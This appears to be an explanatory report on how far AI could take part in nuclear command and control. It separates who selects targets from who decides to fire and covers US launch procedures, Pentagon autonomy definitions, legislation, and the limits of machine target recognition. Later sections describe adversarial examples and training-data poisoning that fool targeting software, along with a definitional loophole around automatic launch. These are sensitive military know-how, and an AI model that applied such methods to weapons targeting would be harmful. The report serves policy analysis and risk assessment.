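# Levels of AI Involvement in Nuclear Weapons: Who Chooses the Target and Who Decides to Fire

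## How a decision to use nuclear weapons is made and carried out

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each needs a way to decide whether to use them and to carry out that decision. The system for doing this is usually called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It consists of the people, sensors, communication links and procedures through which leaders receive warning and order or withhold nuclear use. Computers have been part of it since the 1950s, and armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence (AI). AI's eventual role could range from sorting radar data for an officer to choosing a target and firing.

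Any strike involves two separate choices, target selection (what the weapon will strike) and the firing decision (whether to use it now). In the United States, whose procedures are the best documented, retaliation against an attack would proceed through warning, assessment, a choice among prepared options, the president's authorization, transmission of the order, launch by crews, and flight. Target selection comes before all these steps, often by years.

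### Target planning in peacetime

American target planning starts with a classified document in which the president sets out what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Knight-Boyle, 2025), describes the steps that follow. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, turn the guidance into increasingly specific instructions. Military planners work out which of an adversary's sites and assets to strike. They match weapons to targets by weighing yield, range and accuracy against the target's size and vulnerability. Lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The resulting strike options go into a "Black Book" that stays near the president at all times.

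US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear forces, continually revises the options as the targets change. Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Chiefs' staff, gave Knight-Boyle the example of Russian missile silos. If Russia dismantles some under an arms control agreement, planners take them out of the option, and if it builds new ones, planners may add them. A silo may have been on the list for decades or for a few months, but people put it there before the crisis began.

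A president who finds none of the prepared options suitable can ask STRATCOM for a new one during a crisis. The military calls this adaptive planning. Planners can put together a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but a strike with hundreds of weapons against entirely new objectives would take longer than a crisis allows, partly because lawyers and planning staffs still have to review it.

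In most conventional strikes, by contrast, forces find a launcher or a command post and hit it within hours or minutes, before it moves, so the same staff may choose the target and decide to fire on the same day. During the 2026 war against Iran, the US military greatly reduced the time targeting took by using AI to analyze intelligence and identify potential targets, according to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, a commentary for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Air forces also bomb fixed sites from lists they drew up long before, so the difference from nuclear strikes is one of degree. It still affects what a machine could take over, because where a target list already exists, a machine could decide to fire without having chosen a target.

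### Warning and assessment

When a large missile lifts off, American infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines almost at once. Ground stations process the signal and pass it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian warning organization in Colorado, to STRATCOM in Nebraska, and to the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. Radars in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts then search for the missile in flight. According to Knight-Boyle, the radars first detect an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch, depending on where it came from.

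Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so a fault or natural effect that causes a false reading in one should not cause one in the other. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a paper on the modernization of American NC3, describes this "dual phenomenology" as a standing requirement of the warning system.

Officers at NORAD and STRATCOM give their commanders an initial assessment of how confident they are that an attack is under way. They base it on sensor data, other intelligence, and whether the country is already in a crisis with the state that seems to have fired. Satellites and radars cannot show whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Weaver told Knight-Boyle that confidence in a warning can be very high but that "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty", and the record of past false alarms supports him.

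If the officers are confident enough, a conference call begins. Advisers join first, then the secretary of defense or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then the president. In a massive surprise attack, the officer in charge would probably bring in the president immediately. The STRATCOM commander would probably explain the strike options. Once the president wants to discuss using nuclear weapons, the call becomes a formal "nuclear decision conference", which the Pentagon command center runs.

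### The order and the launch

In the United States, only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service judges that doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase, the "football", which holds communications equipment and the Black Book of strike options. The president picks an option and proves his identity to the command center with a code on a plastic card, the "biscuit". This code does not unlock the weapons. The center then writes the order as an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons.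 It sends the message by several routes at once, including satellite links and very-low-frequency radio from aircraft that trail long antennas. Very-low-frequency signals penetrate seawater, so submarines can receive the order without surfacing.

Launch crews open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. On land, five crews of two officers each share a squadron of fifty missiles. In peacetime these missiles are aimed at the open ocean, and the crews give them their real targets by entering the number of the strike plan. At the set time, the officers turn their keys together. Two crews are enough to launch, so the missiles would launch even if the other three refused. On a submarine, four officers take part.

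The crews check only that the order is genuine. Knight-Boyle points out that officers in an underground bunker have almost no information about why the president gave it, so they have no basis for judging whether it is lawful. Any human judgment about whether to fire has to come earlier, from the officers who assess the warning, the president, and the senior officers who receive the president's call.

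The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and a president could call the command center to order a strike without any warning of an attack. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that officers would then probably take time to ask questions and bring in advisers, because no attack would be on its way.

### The time available

When missiles are on their way, there is very little time to respond. In the table below, the flight times come from the Congressional Research Service, and the times for detection, transmission and launch come from Knight-Boyle. Both sources give the same estimate of how long the president has to decide.

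| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the attacking missiles | Almost at once |
| Radars detect an intercontinental missile | About 10 minutes after its launch |
| The president considers the options and decides | Less than 10 minutes |
| The command center sends the order | About 1 minute after the decision |
| American land-based missiles fire | As little as 2 minutes after crews receive the order |
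| American submarine-launched missiles are ready | About 15 minutes after the order |
| Attacking warheads arrive from Russian territory | About 30 minutes after launch |
| Attacking warheads arrive from submarines near the coast | About 15 minutes after launch |

The ten-minute figure is an analysts' estimate, and the actual time would depend on where the missiles came from and how fast aides could reach the president. In the submarine case, sending the order and firing would take about three of the fifteen minutes, leaving twelve for detection, assessment, the conference call and the decision. Ronald Reagan, in his memoirs, quoted by Knight-Boyle, complained of having six minutes to decide how to respond to "a blip on a radar scope". Under that pressure, a president might order a launch on the satellite data alone, before the radars had confirmed it.

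The deadline applies only to a leader who wants to fire before the attack arrives. Strategists call this launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. The argument for it is that missile silos cannot move and an adversary knows where they are, so an attack could destroy the missiles still inside. Hays distinguishes it from two slower responses. A state could fire after the first detonations, which he calls launch under attack (other writers use that phrase more loosely), or it could "ride out" the whole attack and then choose its reply. American war plans include elements of all three, and the government deliberately leaves unclear which it would follow.

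A state can wait before responding to a nuclear attack if it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing the attack. Submarines provide most of this capability because an adversary cannot reliably find them at sea, and bombers that have already left their bases add to it. The Congressional Research Service notes that a president could delay a response for these reasons. A second strike also requires that someone with the authority to order it survives and that the order can reach the remaining weapons.

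Analysts disagree about whether the United States should keep the option to launch on warning. In *The Button*, William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and Tom Collina argued that current policy pushes a president toward launching, because the land-based missiles are on high alert and may be lost if the president waits. Defenders reply that the option doesn't commit a president to launching, that a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed responses available strengthens deterrence. They are right that no step in the procedure obliges a president to fire. But the president would have to decide whether to use the option while the information is still poor, and nobody knows how a particular person would behave in those minutes.

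### Why nobody can call a missile back

Knight-Boyle states that crews can neither disarm nor recall land-based and submarine-launched missiles once they have fired them. Crews cannot recall them because a ballistic missile burns its main engines only for the first few minutes of flight. Its warheads then coast along a path that depends on the speed and direction they already have, and they carry no engine that could bring them back. Engineers could fit a charge that destroys the missile on a radio command, as they do on test missiles, but deployed missiles do not carry one. The usual argument against fitting one is that an enemy who learned or forged the signal could destroy an entire retaliatory strike in flight.

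A bomber, unlike a missile, can take off on the first warning, fly toward the target for hours and still turn around on a radio message at any point before it releases its weapons. If the warning is false, sending up bombers wastes fuel and may frighten an adversary, but firing missiles starts a nuclear war. Because a missile can't be recalled, the decision to fire it is the last moment at which human judgment can have any effect.

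### Other nuclear-armed states

Russia resembles the United States most closely, with silo-based missiles, submarines, bombers and an early-warning network. It also moves some of its land-based missiles on vehicles. China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan formally assigns the decision to use them to a committee of civilian and military leaders.

Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and France divides its weapons between submarines and aircraft. Neither has missile silos that an attack could destroy, so neither has much reason to fire on warning. Each British prime minister writes "letters of last resort", which tell submarine captains what to do if they lose all contact with home. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. The letters let a prime minister make part of the firing decision in advance, much as planners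 choose targets in advance, but a human captain still has to open the letter and act on it.

### Automation and AI in the sequence

Automation has been part of American warning systems from the beginning. Hays's history starts with SAGE, a 1950s air defense network whose large computers processed radar data, tracked aircraft and guided interceptors toward them. The first missile-warning radars used automatic signal processing to pick possible launches out of cluttered returns. By the 1970s, Defense Support Program satellites were distinguishing missile plumes from background heat by their infrared signature.

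This older kind of software follows rules written by engineers. A rule might trigger an alert if a heat source exceeds a certain brightness and moves along a certain kind of path. An engineer can read the rule, test it and see why it produced an alert. Mishra and Reiner (2025) report that early-warning systems still rely on rule-based software to identify launches and trajectories, and that human operators then validate the result. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, is a technical primer from the Institute for Security and Technology. Nuclear planners have favored rule-based systems because their logic is transparent and predictable.

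In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples, such as sensor readings of missiles and of other objects, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until it sorts the examples correctly. Like a rule-based program, the trained program may always give the same output for the same input, but nobody wrote the rule it follows. In a deep neural network, that rule is spread across a very large number of these internal numbers, so an officer who receives a surprising alert may be unable to trace its cause.

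Machine learning has begun to be used in the warning stage. Mishra and Reiner cite Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that operators used to see separately. In 2024 the defense contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that classifies objects as missiles or non-missiles by their speed, shape and altitude, to reduce false tracks. But in November 2026 Agahi described existing early-warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data.

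In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, asked companies for AI that would combine video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into a single account of missile and space threats. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that results should appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The software should attach a confidence score to each alert, and the alerts should serve human analysts or "automated workflows". The project is for missile defense, where a mistaken response wastes an interceptor. But software that identifies missiles for defense could also inform a nuclear warning, where a wrong score would matter far more.

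Officers have also proposed using AI elsewhere in the sequence. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports on a panel at an Air Force conference where Major General Ty Neuman, the planning director of the command that runs the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, proposed using AI to route launch orders. Some communication paths might be compromised in a war, and he did not expect a human operator to be able to tell which path was fastest and safest. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* (2026) reports that the Air Force is considering a similar project for its Minuteman III missiles, which would provide one AI interface to the roughly 60 disconnected systems that now hold their maintenance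 data.

None of these proposals would let a machine decide to fire, and officials insist that a human will always make that decision. Hays notes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to use AI at the critical decision points of NC3. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes the Pentagon's use of AI in nuclear operations as currently "taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some work continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of NC3.

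The proposal closest to the president's choice is to use software to help write the options the president chooses from. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in November 2024 that if a president asked for something new, he would like to come back with options in a couple of minutes instead of the couple of hours it might take now. He called this planning rather than decision-making, and TWZ quotes him ruling out any machine like the one in the film *WarGames*, which nearly starts a nuclear war by itself. But an option includes a list of targets. If software helps write one during a crisis, target selection is no longer work that people finished years earlier, and the president and the lawyers have only minutes to check the result.

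## Who chooses the target and who decides to fire

With nuclear weapons, a machine could take over the decision to fire while people still selected the targets, or the reverse. Writers on military AI often rank weapons on a single scale from human control to full autonomy, which works badly here because it doesn't separate these two cases. Separating them requires asking both whether a human or a machine selects the target and whether a human or a machine decides to fire.

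| | A human makes the firing decision | A machine makes the firing decision |
|---|---|---|
| **A human selects the target** | A president orders a strike from options that planners prepared, as in the United States today | Automatic firing at human-chosen targets: planners fix the targets, and a machine decides whether and when to fire |
| **A machine selects the target** | Software picks what to strike, and a human orders the launch | Machine targeting and firing: a machine identifies the target and fires, and no human approves either step |

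The table is a new arrangement for the nuclear case, and no government uses it. There is no agreed scale to use in its place. The Pentagon sorts weapons into three classes by who selects the target, while academic writers more often classify them by the human's position relative to a "loop" of decisions. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* compared these vocabularies and concluded that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning.

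Hard cases need one test for who decides to fire and another for who chooses the target. A machine holds the firing decision if the missiles would launch even if every human involved did nothing. Otherwise, a human holds it. A person has chosen the target if they picked out the particular site, as a planner does by listing a missile silo by its coordinates. An officer who tells a system to destroy "mobile launchers" has named only a class of target, and the machine chooses the target when it finds a launcher and aims at it.

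A human could decide to fire before anyone has a target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes how this could work in air combat. Horowitz's office at the Pentagon rewrote the department's policy on such weapons in 2023. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches a missile, which then turns on its seeker, finds a target with image-recognition software and steers into it. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch. A nuclear equivalent would be a president who orders a strike on an adversary's mobile missiles and leaves software to find them.

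Officials who build a system to fire after ten nuclear explosions on their territory and the loss of all contact with the leadership decide in advance how to respond to those events. Because people always write such conditions, one could argue that machines never make the firing decision. But the officials can't determine in advance whether the sensors will be right about the explosions on a particular night. A British submarine captain has to judge whether the evidence of an attack is right before acting on a letter of last resort, and nobody makes that judgment in an automatic system. If the system relies on a trained neural network, the officials may not even know the exact conditions they have approved.

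### One alert at every level

The levels of machine involvement are easier to compare using a single case. Suppose a country keeps part of its nuclear force in silos, and its satellites detect what appear to be thirty missiles heading toward the silos. Radar has not yet confirmed the detection, so nobody in the command center knows whether the missiles are real. The first warheads would land in twelve minutes. Sending an order and launching takes three minutes, so a leader who wants to fire before they land has nine minutes to decide.

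At the lowest level, usually called decision support, the software gives advice. It combines satellite data with other intelligence, assigns a confidence figure to the warning and displays the prepared strike options. Officers question the figure and call the leader, who can ask whether the two countries are in a crisis, wait a few minutes for radar data, choose an option or choose none. If the leader cannot be reached, nothing launches. A human has to work out what to do and then order it, but the software can still affect the outcome, for instance by listing the immediate strike options first and leaving out the option to wait.

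Under human approval, the software does more of the work. It classifies the attack as real, picks a strike plan, drafts the order and prompts the leader to approve sending it. The leader is now a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot fire without human approval. If the leader refuses, asks for a different plan or lets the nine minutes run out, the missiles are not launched. However, the leader now answers yes or no to the software's judgment instead of forming one, and people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

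The leader's task also depends on who chose the targets and when. If planners chose them years ago, the leader has to judge only whether to fire. If software compiled the target list during the alert, the leader has nine minutes to check both the list and the warning. A leader who reads the list, removes a command post next to a city and approves the rest has helped select the targets. If the leader approves forty sets of coordinates unread, the software alone has selected them.

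With a human veto, the human is "on the loop", meaning that the system fires by itself unless a human intervenes. Suppose it announces that it will launch in nine minutes. The officers see the same screens and have the same doubts as before, but now they have to find grounds for stopping the launch, reach someone with the authority to stop it and get the command through. If they are still arguing at the deadline, or communications have failed, the missiles launch. The veto ends at launch because crews cannot recall a ballistic missile.

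Armed forces already rely on vetoes of this sort in conventional defense. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980, protects ships from incoming missiles and aircraft. According to Horowitz, a human normally controls it directly, but the operator can switch it to an automatic mode when there are too many threats for a person to track. He reports that the Navy has used it safely for decades, most recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. A Phalanx that fires by mistake can kill people, but the damage stays near the ship, so its record is little evidence about the safety of a system whose first mistake could start a nuclear war.

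The next level is automatic firing at human-chosen targets with no veto, which puts the human out of the loop. Planners chose the targets, officials set the conditions for firing, and someone switched the system on, but during the twelve minutes the officers can only watch. A system that fires on sensor warning launches at the nine-minute mark, whether or not the thirty missiles exist. A system that fires only after nuclear explosions and silence from the leadership, the sort of situation for which the Soviet Union built Perimeter, does nothing during the alert and never fires if the report is false. Two systems at the same level can therefore carry very different risks of starting a war by accident.

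When a machine does both the targeting and the firing, no human makes either choice. The system determines that an attack is under way, selects targets and launches. It might search for the adversary's mobile missiles, or strike a suspected headquarters identified from radio traffic. A nuclear-armed uncrewed submarine or aircraft could do this far from any command center. The officers in the example have no task during the twelve minutes, and they may not know which country's territory the weapons will fall on. A false warning could still cause a launch, and the system could also strike the wrong place after a correct warning.

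A designer could also give officers a veto over a machine that selects targets and fires, so that they could stop the launch if they reacted in time. The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" therefore describe only the human's part in the firing decision, not who picked the targets.

Horowitz would stop using terms like "human in the loop" for conventional weapons. He argues that such language implies continuous human oversight, which even existing weapons lack, and that people use "human in the loop" to mean either that a commander authorized the mission or that an operator controls the individual weapon. He prefers to speak of human judgment before the use of force. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, where he finds the phrase awkward but thinks it arguably makes sense, because leaders need to be clear that the decision belongs at the highest level. The phrase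 is also easier to apply to a nuclear launch, which depends on one order, because it is possible to find out whether the missiles would launch without that order, whereas a fighter pilot may make dozens of small decisions in one mission.

### Two meanings of firing after a human locks a target

Discussions of autonomous weapons often focus on whether a human has "locked" the target first. An operator locks a target by selecting the one object the weapon will go to. The phrase "a weapon that acts by itself after a human locks the target" covers two very different arrangements, though it sounds fairly safe.

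In one arrangement, a human orders the launch and the weapon guides itself. Missiles have worked this way for decades. After an American launch crew turns its keys, the missile's guidance system steers it. In June 2025, Ukraine sent small drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia in an operation called Spiderweb. Just Security reports that operators picked the final targets on their screens, and that the drones carried enough AI to adjust their flight after losing radio contact and to detonate on impact by themselves. In both cases, a person decided what to strike and when, and the machine carried out the decision.

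In the other arrangement, a human fixes the target in advance and software decides whether and when to launch. The missile stays in its silo with the coordinates loaded until the software launches it, which may never happen.

If a human orders a launch and the missile guides itself badly, it may miss or hit something near the target, in a war that a human has already chosen to fight. A machine that launches wrongly may start a war that nobody chose, even if the missile hits exactly what the planners intended, so more accurate guidance does not prevent this error.

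The two people who lock the targets also know different things. A soldier who marks a tank and lets the weapon choose the best moment to fire can see the battlefield, wants the tank destroyed, and has decided to attack it. A planner who puts a silo on a list has chosen a target but has not decided on an attack. The planner may be working twenty years before the alert, usually in the hope that nobody will ever use the list.

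### How the Pentagon defines autonomous weapons

The most influential official definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and replaced it in January 2023.

The directive's glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ..." To engage a target is to attack it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype whose operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

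The definitions therefore depend on target selection. The glossary defines this as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets "for engagement". A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is too general. If an operator sends out a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon is choosing its own targets and counts as autonomous.

The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to operators, rank the ones that operators have selected and steer itself in the final approach. It also lets the weapon control the "timing of when to fire". The only condition is that operators keep control over which targets the weapon engages.

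A weapon's class affects how much scrutiny it receives. Most autonomous systems need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. These officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the officials' review for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous systems and operator-supervised defenses like Phalanx are exempt from it. Systems in all three classes must still pass testing and a legal review, and allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

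That last phrase is looser than a requirement for human approval. Horowitz points out that the directive never uses the words "human in the loop", and that its drafters left them out on purpose. The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. Just Security roughly equates the semi-autonomous class with a human in the loop and the operator-supervised class with a human on the loop. This works for most conventional weapons, where an operator who selects a target usually means to attack it at once.

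The definitions may soon change, or may already have changed. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a rapid rewrite if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. By early December no reissued directive had appeared in news coverage, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or finished the update without publishing it. The 2023 wording is the latest public version.

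### Whether automatic nuclear firing would count as autonomous

The directive's list of exclusions covers such things as mines, unguided munitions and cyber capabilities, but not nuclear weapons. This raises the question of how the directive would classify a system that fires by itself at stored nuclear targets. The answer below is an interpretation of the text, not American policy, and no Pentagon official is known to have endorsed it.

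Suppose engineers connect a warning system to a group of missiles, and planners have given each missile one fixed target, a silo in another country. Once an officer switches the system on, it launches the missiles if its software indicates that an attack is under way. Because people chose each target, the system controls only when to fire, which the directive expressly allows in a semi-autonomous weapon. On this reading, a system that could start a nuclear war without human approval would fall into the same class as an ordinary guided bomb and would bypass the senior review that the Pentagon created for autonomous weapons.

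Whether the system is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on whether storing a target in a plan amounts to selecting it for engagement. The definition does not limit how far in advance someone can select a target, which favors the semi-autonomous label. But planners who put a silo in a strike option make it available to a president, who may choose a different option or none. It is natural to say that nobody has selected the silo for engagement until the president gives the order. If so, a machine that takes the president's place completes the selection, and the system is autonomous.

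The case for calling the system autonomous is much stronger if it can choose among several plans. A machine that picks a small strike on military bases over a large one that includes command posts has decided which targets to engage, even though people wrote both target lists. The label is debatable only if the system has a single fixed list.

The word "operator" is also hard to apply. An operator has to make the selection, and the directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. A planner at Strategic Command in Nebraska does not operate a missile in Wyoming. The officer who switches the system on might qualify, but that officer may never have seen the target list, and it is hard to argue that switching the system on amounts to selecting every silo on the list.

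It is also possible that none of the three classes would apply, because the directive covers only weapon systems and the Pentagon might regard a computer that sends launch orders as part of the command network. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, proposes that the military close this gap by treating software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when and what to strike. The proposal concerns AI in warfare generally, but a computer that decides when to launch nuclear missiles would fit the description well.

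Target lists can also go out of date. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the commander's original choice still allows the swarm to hunt them down one by one. A list of silos avoids this problem because silos cannot move, but a list of mobile missile units does not. A machine that had to find those units again after months of movement would be doing much of the selecting itself.

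Such a system would face other obstacles. The directive's requirement for appropriate human judgment also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, and a reviewer could well find that a machine-ordered nuclear launch fails it. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which set out American nuclear policy, the United States also committed to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. The Pentagon is therefore unlikely to use the gap in the directive's definitions to build an automatic launcher.

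Because of this gap, a law or treaty that borrowed the directive's definition to ban "autonomous" nuclear weapons could fail to cover automatic firing at human-chosen targets. The directive was written with conventional weapons in mind, for which a commander has normally authorized the use of force before anyone activates the weapon. The main danger there is that the weapon attacks the wrong thing, and the moment of firing is a technical detail. With nuclear weapons, the target may be beyond dispute, and the decision to fire matters most.

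### Two questions in legislation and risk assessment

American lawmakers have begun to treat the two questions separately. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense policy bill, which would bar the military from using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban would apply whether a human or a machine chose the target, so nobody would need to settle what counts as selecting a target. The committee did not adopt a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would therefore allow software to pick nuclear targets, as long as a human orders the launch.

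Some years earlier, Hruby and Miller (2021) made a similar division in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2021 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. The paper sorts the possible uses of AI in nuclear forces and separates command and control from autonomous nuclear weapons.

In command and control, they see recognizable benefits in using AI to make communications more reliable or to support human decisions. They consider these uses relatively low in risk and probably stabilizing, though more technical research is needed. But they call automated retaliatory launch, in which a machine orders the counterattack, "highly risky" and say that states should avoid it.

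Their other category covers weapons that could travel long distances, loiter, steer around obstacles and identify targets automatically. They found that the technology of 2021 had trouble recognizing objects reliably, responding in real time, planning routes without satellite navigation and resisting cyberattacks. They call fully autonomous nuclear weapons "highly risky" too. They think the weapons should be banned "until the technology is better understood and proven", both because of these problems and because the weapons might cause instability.

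Although the two verdicts use the same words, the ban on fully autonomous weapons is provisional, and part of the case for it weakens as the technology improves. Image recognition and navigation have advanced considerably since 2021, so anyone relying only on the technical objections would have to recheck them today. The advice against automated launch has no such time limit in the paper's summary.

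Hruby and Miller also describe a weakness that better software might not fix. An AI system can fail badly in situations outside its rules or training, which engineers call brittleness. The usual remedy is more data. A program that recognizes ships, for example, can learn from a large number of photographs. For missile launches, engineers have recordings of real ones and can add simulations of missiles that are new or rarely tested. But Hruby and Miller say there is very little real data on failures of early-warning systems, so engineers would have to invent most of the examples. A program that decides whether a nuclear attack has begun would have no real attack to learn from, because no country with a missile-warning system has ever suffered one.

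## Weapons that would identify a target and fire without human approval

A nuclear weapon that chose its own target would be useful mainly against things that move. Russia, China and North Korea carry some of their nuclear missiles on heavy trucks called mobile launchers, and most nuclear-armed states have missiles on submarines. After a satellite photographs a launcher, it may drive away before a missile can reach it.

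Suppose a truck-mounted launcher drives off at 60 kilometers an hour just as an attacker fires a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive. The launcher could end up anywhere within 30 kilometers, an area of about 2,800 square kilometers. A warhead that destroys any launcher within 5 kilometers covers about 79 square kilometers, so the attacker would need at least 36 warheads to be sure of destroying the launcher. Roads and rivers would limit where it could go, but any delay between photographing it and firing the missile would widen the area. A weapon that could search for the launcher on arrival might need only one warhead. An ordinary ballistic warhead falls too fast to search a wide area, so designers would probably choose a slower vehicle, such as a cruise missile, a drone or an uncrewed submarine.

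### How hard mobile launchers and submarines are to find

The best-known hunt for mobile launchers took place during the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq fired about 90 Scud missiles with conventional warheads, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the American-led coalition flew roughly 1,500 sorties against the launchers and their hiding places. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers. After the war, the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. The crews seem to have mostly hit decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers on their instruments. Patrolling aircraft saw 42 launches but located a target well enough to drop weapons only eight times.

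Sensors and software have improved enormously since then. During the twelve-day war of June 2025, Israel said it had destroyed roughly half of Iran's missile launchers, though Iran was still firing on the last day. Israeli aircraft could fly almost freely over western Iran, which no air force could expect to do over Russia or China. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows how much AI contributed. Agahi reported that AI greatly shortened the American targeting process in the 2026 war against Iran, but a faster process does not prove that software can find a hidden launcher unaided.

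Several states are putting AI into the sensors such a search would use. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for a Stockholm peace research institute, lists Chinese observation satellites, early-warning radars and bombers among the systems with AI functions. Software can search satellite images far faster than analysts can, and it can compare them with radar data and radio intercepts.

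To avoid retaliation, an attacker would need to find all of a country's launchers at once, which is much harder than finding some of them. If a country has 100 launchers and its adversary can locate each one at a given moment with 90 percent probability, the adversary will miss about ten. At 99 percent, assuming the chances are independent, it has only a 37 percent chance of locating all 100. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that second-strike capability now depends largely on how hard it is to find mobile missiles and submarines and track them until a weapon arrives. They think machine learning could in principle help an attacker, but caution that a disarming strike needs the information in real time.

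Submarines are even harder to find, because light and most radio waves travel only a short way through seawater. A searcher depends mainly on sound, and modern missile submarines are very quiet. The US Navy followed some noisy Soviet submarines during the Cold War. Horowitz and colleagues point out that an uncrewed vessel could try to shadow a submarine for weeks, since it has no crew to relieve. But it would first have to find the submarine and then keep up with it. No navy has publicly shown that it can track all of another nuclear power's missile submarines at once.

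### From sensor data to release

Suppose a country sends an uncrewed aircraft with one nuclear bomb to search a forested region for mobile launchers. The aircraft has no target coordinates, and no human will approve the attack.

First, the aircraft collects data with cameras, radar and infrared sensors. A launcher crew can hide under a bridge or a net, or leave an inflatable copy of the launcher beside the road with a heater inside. An enemy can also jam the aircraft's satellite navigation, or "spoof" it by broadcasting false signals that the receiver processes as real. Spoofing produces a wrong position without the lost-position warning that jamming triggers, so an aircraft near a border could search the wrong country.

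Next, software classifies what the sensors have picked up. A typical image classifier has learned a fixed set of categories, such as launcher, tank and fuel truck, and for every object it gives these categories scores that add up to 100 percent. It may therefore give a mobile crane a high score as a launcher because the crane looks more like a launcher than anything else on the list. Engineers can add an "unknown" category, but they have to guess what unknown objects will look like.

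SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that also published Saalman's survey, described a major weakness of automatic target recognition in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020). Image-recognition software finds correlations among groups of pixels without a general concept of the object. The report cites experiments in which changes too small for a person to see made a program mislabel an image completely, and others in which a program identified meaningless patterns as familiar objects with more than 99 percent confidence.

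An enemy can also trick the software into misidentifying targets. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, describe "adversarial examples", inputs crafted so that a trained model reliably gives the wrong answer. A launcher crew might paint their vehicle with a pattern that makes the software classify it as a timber truck, or paint timber trucks so that the software classifies them as launchers. In 2019 no robust defense existed. Researchers have since developed defenses with mathematical guarantees, but these generally cover only small, specified changes to an image, and an army could repaint the whole vehicle. An enemy with access to the training data could also corrupt it so that the software learned to misidentify targets.

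Even without enemy interference, the software could flag more ordinary vehicles than launchers, because ordinary vehicles are so much more common. Suppose the region holds 40 launchers and 40,000 other heavy vehicles, and the software recognizes 95 percent of the launchers but mistakes one in a thousand of the other vehicles for a launcher. It would flag 38 launchers and 40 other vehicles, so more than half of its targets would be wrong. The error rates are invented, but any search for a rare object among many common ones has this problem.

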